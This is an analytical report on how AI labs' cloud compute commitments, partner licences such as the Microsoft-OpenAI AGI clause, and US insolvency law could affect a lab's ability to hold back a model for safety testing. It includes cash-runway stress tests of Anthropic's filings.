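Anthropic's disclosed commitments rose as it amended its registration statement. The original version, dated 26 October 2026, put its minimum spending with Google at about $114.5 billion. The 2 November amendment raised this to $121.3 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The 10 November amendment put Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026.

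The table shows the main contracts for cloud capacity. Anthropic's lease of equipment from Broadcom is separate.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
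| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion. Sean calculates that this would be roughly $34 billion a year if Anthropic paid each minimum evenly over its contract. At that rate, Anthropic would owe the three companies about $17 billion during a six-month safety delay, however little of their capacity it used.

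Anthropic's total exposure may exceed $900.9 billion. It has also agreed to buy more capacity based on Google's own AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which it estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of obligations because the final cost depends on prices, how much capacity suppliers deliver and how Anthropic deploys it.

Many of these commitments have been firm for some time. In late September, a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, reported that a confidential draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners. The later totals cover more types of obligation, so subtracting the earlier figure from them doesn't show how much new capacity Anthropic ordered that autumn.

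Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it than it has made to its computing suppliers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which would cover less than two months of its computing commitments for the following year.

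The company has been trying to narrow this gap by offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts that commit them to minimum spending. Those contracts would steady its revenue while it held back a new model. They would help less if it withdrew a model that customers were already using, because the customers might have grounds to end their contracts.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic must commit to data centres years ahead, while its future revenue is still uncertain. He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That leaves a margin for bad luck, but a long safety delay could push growth below the planned level.

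### The SpaceXAI contracts

SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and makes the competing Grok models. The original May 2026 deal was worth nearly $45 billion over three years if neither side used its right to leave early, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

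The two companies later expanded the deal and postponed the exit dates. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms each company disclosed. The terms in SpaceX's June prospectus allowed termination notice from about August 2026. Anthropic's October filing describes two agreements, which allow notice from January and March 2027 respectively, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027. The combined price is also higher than the original $1.25 billion a month, and should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

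From March 2027, Anthropic could give notice on both SpaceXAI agreements and owe at most about $9.3 billion for the remaining three months. During a long safety delay, Anthropic could therefore cut its SpaceXAI bill faster than its bill from any other large supplier.

SpaceXAI can end the contract just as quickly, without giving a reason. It might want the chips to train Grok, or find a customer willing to pay more. Building a large data centre takes much longer than 90 days, so Anthropic could replace the capacity in time only if another supplier had some to spare.

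For now, SpaceX seems to want more of Anthropic's business. Anthropic is its largest customer, and Musk said in November that Anthropic might seek another 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

### Musk's statement about harm to humanity

When the companies announced the original deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

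The disclosed terms don't show that Musk's post describes a contract right. The passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted in Willison (2026) lets either side leave on 90 days' notice and doesn't mention harm. Zinner likewise describes only the notice periods in Anthropic's filing. SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not need to file the agreements because of the 90-day exit, so an undisclosed clause about harm could exist. After the initial periods end, such a clause would add little unless it let SpaceXAI take back the capacity in less than 90 days.

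A supplier's right to withdraw computing power could in principle help enforce a safety pledge. If a lab released a model it had promised to hold back, a supplier could act within days, whereas a regulator or court might need months. Amazon acted this quickly in January 2021, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts after about a day's notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

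The right to reclaim chips would work as a safety measure only if the contract clearly defined harm and the judge had no stake in the result. Musk controls a competitor of Anthropic and could gain from reclaiming the chips it uses. A vague right could also discourage caution, since a supplier might argue that a lab was harming people by withholding a useful model. A better clause would let the supplier act only after a specific event, such as an independent evaluator finding that the lab had released a model without completing the tests in its published policy.

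### Investment paid as cloud credits

A cloud company can pay for shares in a lab with credits for its own computing services instead of cash. The investor may report a large sum, but the lab can spend the credits only on the services that the agreement covers. It can't use them to pay salaries, outside safety testers or another cloud company.

The provider also has considerable control over when the lab uses its credits. It may issue them in instalments, set expiry dates, or let the lab use them only as new data centres open. An expiry date can encourage the lab to start a large training run sooner.

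Suppose a lab has no revenue, $2 billion in cash and $6 billion in credits from a cloud provider. Each month it spends $600 million in credits on computing power and $400 million in cash on everything else. Its cash runs out after five months, with $3 billion of credits unspent. Dividing its combined $8 billion by its total monthly costs of $1 billion would wrongly suggest eight months. If the provider stops honouring the credits at the start, the lab has to buy the same computing power with cash and lasts only two months. It might later win damages, but too late to pay for the rest of its safety tests.

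Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI are the best-known example. In November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and that a significant part of it was computing power, divided into instalments. Microsoft supported Altman's return. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to withhold the credits, but OpenAI's directors knew how much the company depended on Microsoft's computing power.

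Even a cash investment can work partly like credits if the lab has to spend much of it with the investor. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, describes such commitments among the partnerships it examined, which were Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Anthropic's filing describes Amazon's and Google's recent investments as share purchases, which give Anthropic more freedom than credits would. In an emergency, Anthropic could spend the cash on salaries and testing first, although it would still owe its suppliers their minimum payments.

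### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and Ortutay reports that it doesn't plan to list its shares until 2027. The table shows the largest cloud deals that OpenAI and its suppliers had announced, or that newspapers had reported, by February 2026. The companies may have changed these deals since.

| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over roughly five years |
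| Microsoft | $250 billion of additional cloud services |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, later expanded by $100 billion over eight years |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion |

These add up to about $720 billion. In November 2025, Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that some of the $1.4 trillion consisted of plans that OpenAI could still change. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $720 billion OpenAI would owe for unused capacity, or when it could leave each contract.

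At least one supplier has been unwilling to rely on OpenAI alone. The Information reported that OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom had an $18 billion financing problem, and that Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40 percent of the chips. Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's technology, would then also have some influence over how much computing power OpenAI gets.

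### A stress test of Anthropic's cash

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a lab could keep paying its bills without raising more money:

months of cash = cash ÷ (monthly commitments + other monthly costs − monthly revenue)

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. It had $70.7 billion in commitments due over the following year, or $5.9 billion a month. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. If revenue fell by 60 percent, to $2.3 billion a month, commitments would exceed revenue by about $3.6 billion a month. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover that gap for roughly three years.

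This leaves out salaries and other costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.5 billion, of which $9.9 billion went on computing and infrastructure. The remaining $7.7 billion or so is about $2.6 billion a month. Some of that may be pay in shares, which uses no cash, so the estimates that include it are probably somewhat pessimistic.

The commitments also grow. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them before the end of 2030. From October 2027, they average about $9.8 billion a month if that total includes the first year's $70.7 billion, and about $11.6 billion if it doesn't. The table uses the lower average.

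The last column adds the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised from its November offering and the accompanying private share sale, for a total of about $249.5 billion. The total does not account for spending since September. Figures not given in months are in billions of dollars a month.

| Scenario | Commitments | Other costs | Revenue | Gap | Months on September cash | Months with November's money |
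|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year commitments, revenue unchanged | 5.9 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 47 | 90 |
| First-year commitments, revenue down 60%, no other costs | 5.9 | 0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 36 | 69 |
| First-year commitments, revenue down 60% | 5.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 21 | 40 |
| Later commitments, revenue down 60% | 9.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 13 | 25 |

Ortutay wrote that Anthropic would probably run out of cash quickly if it could not raise more soon. Based on the first year's commitments, that looks too pessimistic, especially after the offering, but it becomes more plausible later in the decade. To cover the later commitments and its other costs at their present level, Anthropic would need quarterly revenue of about $37 billion, more than twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

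Anthropic could also reduce its bill in a slump by no longer buying short-term computing capacity. Rijo attributes the company's third-quarter operating loss to about $5 billion of such capacity. If the first-year commitments include the full price of the SpaceXAI contracts, leaving those contracts would save up to $3.1 billion a month, or half the gap in the third scenario. But either step would leave less capacity for winning back customers.

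A temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's main model would be much easier to survive than a lasting fall in revenue. If the withdrawal cut revenue by 60 percent for three months and every customer then returned, Anthropic would lose about $10.2 billion in revenue, equal to roughly 4 percent of its cash after the offering. At present it could afford that loss, so its executives couldn't reasonably claim that minimum payments forced them to keep the model available.

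The same decision could be far more dangerous in a few years. If Anthropic had $30 billion in cash in 2029 and, each month, $10 billion in revenue, $9.8 billion in commitments and $2.6 billion in other costs, it would be losing $2.4 billion a month and have about a year to raise money. A three-month withdrawal that cut revenue by 60 percent would raise the monthly loss to $8.4 billion and use up $25.2 billion, leaving less than $5 billion. Anthropic would then be seeking new investment when it was almost out of cash and had gone a quarter without its main product.

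### Would suppliers renegotiate?

A supplier that depends on a lab may prefer accepting less money to driving the lab into insolvency. Amazon, for example, owns a large stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion that Amazon's cloud customers have committed to spend. Suing Anthropic over an unpaid bill could damage both the stake and the future revenue.

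How far a supplier will compromise depends on what else it can do with the capacity. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion for the coming year and can afford $7 billion. If the supplier could rent the same chips to other customers for only $5 billion, it would do better to accept the $7 billion, but if it could get $8 billion elsewhere, it would have reason to take the chips back.

A lab in trouble during an industry-wide slump might therefore find its suppliers fairly flexible, as long as they weren't short of cash themselves. If a lab instead paused for safety reasons while its competitors were growing, its suppliers could easily find other customers, so they might agree to cancel the minimum payments. But the capacity would go to competitors that had not paused, and the lab would have trouble catching up afterwards.

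US natural gas pipeline companies, fearing shortages, signed take-or-pay contracts that committed them to pay producers for large amounts of gas over many years, whether or not they took it. When demand fell in the 1980s, the companies owed billions of dollars for gas they couldn't sell. Producers settled most of the claims for a small fraction of what the contracts entitled them to. But Columbia Gas, one of the largest pipeline companies, still had too many expensive contracts and filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

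Anthropic would also have to negotiate with several suppliers at once. Each would gain if the others accepted less, because Anthropic would then have more cash left to pay it. Amazon might refuse to cut its minimum until Google and Microsoft had cut theirs. The talks could easily outlast a six-month delay, and Anthropic would have to keep paying in the meantime.

Like lenders granting a waiver, suppliers that agreed to lower payments would probably want something in return. They would also want to know when the lab expected to earn enough to pay them. A lab holding back its most valuable model would have to give them a release date, and could find it harder to postpone that date if safety tests went badly.

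## A partner's licence to use a lab's models

A licence is permission to use someone else's intellectual property (IP), such as an AI model, its code or the research methods behind it. A partner with a broad enough licence could release a model that the lab is holding back.

How much a partner's licence threatens a safety delay depends mostly on which models it covers. If a cloud company can sell access only to models the lab has already launched, it has nothing new to sell during the delay. If its rights begin when the lab finishes training a model, the lab has to rely on the licence's safety terms or the partner's caution to prevent an early release. A partner that doesn't have the model's weights would also need the lab's help, or a court order, to run it.

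### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the broadest known. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. The 2019 contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

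A clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI excluded AGI, and anything OpenAI built afterwards, from Microsoft's rights. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, explained that only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, and that Microsoft would keep the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The clause therefore let a nonprofit board withhold OpenAI's most powerful systems from the company's largest investor.

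A later agreement added a financial test for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would pass it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, presents this report alongside the companies' own statements. Wired reported in 2025 that OpenAI's board kept its separate power to declare AGI, but that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could pass the financial test.

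Profit is a poor measure of danger, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might never come close to earning $100 billion. The profit test would also be least likely to end a partner's rights when the lab was in financial distress, because the lab would find it hard to argue that its systems could make that much.

Microsoft gained from every year that passed without a declaration, because it kept receiving new models and a share of OpenAI's revenue. For OpenAI, a declaration would have freed its later models from the licence and ended the revenue sharing, but it would also have angered Microsoft, which supplied most of its computing power, and probably led to a lawsuit. The power to make one was most useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations. This weakened it as a safety measure, because Microsoft could have dismissed even a sincere declaration as a bargaining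 tactic.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

The AGI clause didn't cover dangerous models that fell short of AGI. For those, the companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a statement to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff documented the risks they had found, the tests they had run and the protections they had added. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft then carried out its own review of each product.

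Microsoft had already bypassed the board at least once. In November 2022, about three months before it announced Bing Chat, it began publicly testing a chatbot in India through its Bing search engine. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found evidence that this early version had some of the problems that later made Bing Chat notorious. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the test exposed users to GPT-4 without their knowledge. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

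A Microsoft spokesman at first denied part of this account, telling The New York Times in 2024 that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the newspaper published the denial, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that after learning of the tests, the board did nothing to stop a wider launch.

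OpenAI's directors also seem to have found out late. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote in 2025 that one of them heard about the test from an employee in a hallway. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

The test was small, and its known problems were strange and hostile replies, with no reports of serious harm. It is still the best evidence of what a partner can do with a working copy of a model. The joint board could review only what the companies brought to it, and it did not control Microsoft's servers. Few people at Microsoft needed to be involved. The Lokmat Times, citing a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, wrote that only a few Microsoft teams had access to the inner workings of OpenAI's models, including their code and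 weights.

### The price of Microsoft's consent

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which SoftBank wanted finished by the end of the year, also needed Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by then. Court documents that GeekWire examined in January 2026 show that Microsoft's contracts gave it a right to approve "Major Decisions", and that it consented to the restructuring.

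Microsoft had strong financial reasons to want a new structure. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told its board to expect a $92 billion return on the investment, according to GeekWire's report of testimony in Musk's lawsuit. The restructuring removed the cap on that return. Otherwise, the cap would have risen by 20 percent a year from 2025.

Microsoft also got a better licence. OpenAI (2025) announced these terms on 28 October 2025:

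- Microsoft's stake became roughly 27 percent of the new corporation, worth about $135 billion.
- Its rights to models and products, which had been due to end in 2030, would continue through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
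- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would have to respect limits on computing power.

In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI made its $250 billion cloud commitment to Microsoft in the same deal.

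The panel protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but it wasn't a safety body. It would meet only after OpenAI had made the declaration, and it would decide whether a model was capable enough to count as AGI, not whether anyone should release it. The computing limits were also a weak restraint. OpenAI described them as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so Microsoft could have built a model well beyond those without reaching the limits.

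The most important change for safety was extending Microsoft's licence to models made after AGI, which the original clause had excluded entirely. OpenAI gave up that protection in a negotiation about its corporate structure, when it was growing quickly and had other investors waiting.

### What the guardrails might mean

Neither company has said publicly what "appropriate safety guardrails" are or who decides whether they are adequate. The phrase could mean that OpenAI can refuse to hand over a model until the guardrails exist, or that Microsoft receives the model anyway and must add protections before offering it to customers. The full agreement may settle which reading is correct. The public wording is as vague as the "as appropriate" language that Stelling and colleagues found in labs' own safety policies.

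During a six-month delay, the first reading would let OpenAI withhold the model until its tests were complete. The second would let Microsoft launch a product while OpenAI was still testing, if Microsoft decided that its own filters and monitoring were good enough. Under either reading, the phrase covers only models made after AGI, and OpenAI announced no safety condition for earlier ones.

Microsoft's licence might cover a model even if OpenAI keeps it internal. The October terms counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as part of the research IP that Microsoft could use. A model awaiting safety tests might not fit that description, since OpenAI would intend to release it eventually, but the ordinary licence to models could then cover it. However, a right to use a model in research does not necessarily include a right to sell it, and OpenAI has announced no date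 by which it must deliver a finished model. The public terms do not oblige OpenAI to hand over a model before release, but it is unclear whether they allow it to refuse.

The OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee can halt releases, but no public term extends that power to Microsoft's products. If the committee halted the release of a model that Microsoft already had, the decision might stop OpenAI from using the model in ChatGPT without stopping Microsoft from using it in Copilot.

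### The terms in force since April 2026

The October agreement lasted six months in its original form. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new investors, including Amazon, which planned to invest up to $50 billion. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive and that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI's *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft*). According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

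On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical accounts of an amended agreement.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | Continued | Ended |
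| OpenAI's choice of cloud companies | Restricted for some products | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Microsoft's |
| Expert panel | Verified a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |
| Research rights | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Safety guardrails | Required for models made after AGI | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft all took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. GeekWire, citing The Information, reported that the payments are capped at $38 billion.

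The terms missing from the April announcement may still apply, because the companies amended the existing agreement and published only a summary. But the guardrails, the only safety condition in the licence that has been made public, applied to models made after AGI. If the companies have abandoned the process for determining when AGI arrives, the guardrails may have no starting date, and so no effect, even if they are still in the agreement.

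The requirement to launch first on Microsoft's cloud gives Microsoft priority over other clouds once OpenAI decides to launch a product. It does not itself stop OpenAI from delaying a launch, and the companies announced no launch dates.

### Cloud companies' rights to Claude

Three of Anthropic's investors and suppliers also sell access to its Claude models: Amazon through Bedrock, Google through Vertex AI and Microsoft through Foundry. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would also offer its full developer platform inside Amazon's cloud, with the same account and billing that customers use for Amazon's other services.

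These look like rights to distribute models that Anthropic has chosen to release. Only Amazon's is known to include a promise about future models. When Amazon first invested in 2023, the companies said Anthropic had made a long-term commitment to give Amazon's cloud customers access to future generations of its models. They published no delivery date, and a promise to include Amazon in later launches doesn't give it a right to a model that Anthropic is still testing. Google and Microsoft have announced no right to unreleased models either, though the blacked-out parts of Anthropic's agreements could contain one.

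| Company | What it licenses | Publicly known rights before release |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from OpenAI | Models and products, for its own use and for resale | Research rights to internal models, under the October 2025 terms |
| Amazon, from Anthropic | Access to Claude through its cloud | None, apart from the general promise of future models |
| Google, from Anthropic | Access to Claude through its cloud | None |
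| Microsoft, from Anthropic | Access to Claude through its cloud and in Copilot | None |

Distribution rights matter more when a lab wants to withdraw a model it has already released. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, Amazon copies each supplier's model into accounts that Amazon staff run and the supplier cannot enter. If Anthropic discovered a serious danger in a model on Bedrock, it would need Amazon to switch the model off, and the terms on withdrawal are not public. Amazon would probably agree quickly in an emergency but might resist if the danger was uncertain and large customers depended on the model.

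A cloud company could also promote a competitor's models while Anthropic delayed its own. This would hurt Anthropic because much of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces.

### Trading wider rights for cash

A lab that runs short of money can license its technology to raise cash without taking on debt or diluting shareholders, and its board can usually grant a licence without a shareholder vote. A large partner may therefore be able to buy rights that the lab had previously refused to sell.

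Suppose a lab has $3 billion in cash, loses $1.5 billion a month, and wants to test a new model for six months before releasing it. A partner offers the additional $6 billion the lab needs in return for a licence to all its models, including the new one. The deal pays for the testing, but if the licence has no safety condition, the partner can release the model in the first month. The lab could keep its own safety pledge, but the public would lose most of the pledge's benefit.

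A safety condition would lower the price, because the partner would pay less for a model it had to leave unused until the lab approved it than for one it could sell at once. A lab with several interested partners might accept the lower price, but a lab with one partner and two months of cash would find that difficult.

OpenAI's experience suggests that having alternatives is important. In April 2026, with Amazon offering it money, OpenAI negotiated an end to Microsoft's exclusive licence. GeekWire reported that Amazon began previewing OpenAI's models on Bedrock less than 24 hours after the change. OpenAI can now sell similar licences to other companies, which should help it get a better price in a crisis. But each new licence could let another company release a model that OpenAI wanted to hold back.

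Microsoft would still be in a strong position if OpenAI got into financial trouble. In early 2026, OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", Windows Central reported. OpenAI also warned that it could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. OpenAI called this a standard legal disclosure.

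Microsoft is also a creditor. OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the annual report figures cited in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That is about three months of the revenue Microsoft recorded from OpenAI over the previous year, which totalled $24.1 billion, so the debt may reflect ordinary billing. But if OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft could offer to accept broader research rights or a looser definition of the guardrails in place of some of the cash.

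Microsoft's interest in those rights is less certain than it was a few years ago. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that it had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and that he had wanted to secure access to the IP the partnership produced. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft had since begun building its own frontier models. Microsoft will have less reason to release a finished model that OpenAI is holding back as unsafe if its own models become competitive, and much more reason if they fall behind.

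## What happens to models and safety pledges in insolvency

No leading AI lab has gone through insolvency, so predictions rest mostly on general US law. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found virtually no bankruptcy cases involving AI assets. The best-known case, the software start-up Builder.ai's in 2025, mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its technology, and did little to settle how a court would treat a valuable model.

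### Whom directors serve as the money runs out

The Delaware Supreme Court held in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007) that directors' duties do not pass from shareholders to creditors when a company nears insolvency, though many people believe they do. Being near insolvency therefore does not by itself allow lenders to sue the directors of a struggling Delaware lab for spending its last cash on six months of safety tests.

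The foundation held radio licences and had agreed to let a start-up, Clearwire, use them. According to the foundation, Clearwire then had about $29.2 million in cash, needed $24.3 million of it for future spectrum payments, and was spending $2.1 million a month with almost no revenue. The remaining cash would last about two months. The foundation sued three Clearwire directors who worked for Goldman Sachs, the start-up's main investor, arguing that directors of a company in this "zone of insolvency" owed duties directly to its creditors.

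The court held that in such a zone "the focus for Delaware directors does not change", so they still serve the company and its shareholders. Once the company is actually insolvent, creditors can sue directors for breach of duty, but only derivatively, meaning on the company's behalf and with any damages going to the company.

Vice Chancellor Laster, the judge in the ThoughtWorks case, set out the resulting rules in *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2015). The investment firm EBF owned the stock and lowest-ranking debt of Athilon, a financial company. Quadrant, which held higher-ranking notes, alleged that Athilon's board had paid EBF interest it could have deferred, paid excessive fees to an EBF affiliate, and made riskier investments. EBF would gain if the investments succeeded, while other creditors would bear most of the loss if they failed. In 2014, Laster allowed the claims about interest and fees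 to proceed but dismissed the one about risk. In 2015, he ruled that Quadrant needed to show only that Athilon was insolvent when the suit began, even if it had recovered since.

On Laster's reading of the cases, directors of an insolvent company serve everyone with a claim on its remaining value, a group that now includes creditors. They can keep the company running in good faith even if creditors end up losing more. They can also pay one outside creditor ahead of another of equal rank. Courts still apply the business judgment rule, under which they don't second-guess informed, disinterested decisions made in good faith.

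An insolvent lab's board could therefore finish safety tests if it honestly believed that a careful launch would increase the company's value. It could also pay the lab's security contractor before other suppliers. The same rule would protect a board that honestly chose to launch immediately. A director who rushed out a model so the lab could repay his own fund would face much more legal risk.

### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's duties

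Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom to favour safety, because they must balance shareholders' returns against other interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter contains no insolvency exception to this duty, but it is unclear how a board should weigh shareholders' financial interests when the shares are worthless.

The same law makes the duty hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they would benefit from its stated purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would have been enough, so even a small fund could sue. It could claim that the directors had neglected either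 safety or profits, but either claim would probably fail, because an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the law unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

Creditors are affected by a lab's conduct, but those without enough shares apparently can't sue over how directors balance competing interests, even after insolvency, because the ownership test also covers derivative suits. Amazon and Google could meet that test because they own shares in Anthropic, but someone whom a dangerous model might harm could not. OpenAI is a partial exception because the attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the nonprofit that controls it and could act on the public's behalf.

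### The first days of a Chapter 11 case

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its business. Suppose the lab with the unreleased model enters Chapter 11 two months into its six months of tests.

A bankruptcy filing immediately halts most attempts to collect money. Lenders can't seize assets, and a creditor with a right of set-off, like Amazon's against Anthropic, needs the court's permission to use it. Regulators can still enforce safety laws. Existing managers normally stay in charge, and shareholders can usually keep electing directors, so Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would still choose most of the board at this stage.

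At first, the same executives still decide who can access the weights, how many safety researchers to keep and what to spend on security. They need the judge's approval for transactions outside the ordinary course of business, which would include selling the weights. But a lab that launches several models a year could plausibly treat another launch as ordinary business, so it might release the untested model without asking the judge. Creditors hoping for revenue would have little reason to object.

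If the managers commit fraud or grossly mismanage the company, the judge can appoint a trustee to replace them. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee always takes over, mainly to turn the company's property into cash. The business usually stops operating, so there may be no safety team left to advise on who should get the model weights.

### New lenders and secured creditors

A bankrupt lab would probably need a new loan within days. To help it get one, the court can rank the new lender ahead of the company's unsecured creditors, and sometimes ahead of existing secured lenders. The new lender can set conditions, such as a detailed budget and a deadline for selling the business.

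These conditions can give the lender considerable control. Kenneth Ayotte and Edward Morrison's *Creditor Control and Conflict in Chapter 11* (2009) examined large companies that filed for Chapter 11 in 2001. It found that senior lenders used line-item budgets and other strict loan terms to control companies during bankruptcy, while shareholders and managers had little or no influence. Boards had replaced 70 percent of chief executives in the two years before the filing. Different people might therefore be making a lab's safety decisions by the time its bankruptcy case begins.

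A 75-day sale deadline would fall well before the lab in the example finished its remaining four months of tests. The budget would also determine which staff stayed. A lender focused on the sale price would pay to keep the engineers who could run the model for a buyer, but might see the safety researchers as an avoidable cost. Those researchers could easily find other jobs, and would have less reason to stay once their shares were worthless.

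The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX made this kind of choice with its subsidiary Embed. According to a disclosure statement by FTX (2024), twelve bidders initially valued Embed at about $35 million on average, but the best final offer was $1 million, from Embed's founder. FTX decided to wind the business down, signed short-term retention agreements with ten employees and dismissed the other 19.

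Security spending is more likely to survive insolvency than safety research. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that the law protects model weights mainly as trade secrets, and only if their owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Distressed companies often cut security staff and budgets, and may then have trouble proving that they took those steps. A theft could also destroy most of the weights' sale value. Lenders therefore have a financial reason to pay for security, but no comparable reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, unless bidders ask for the results.

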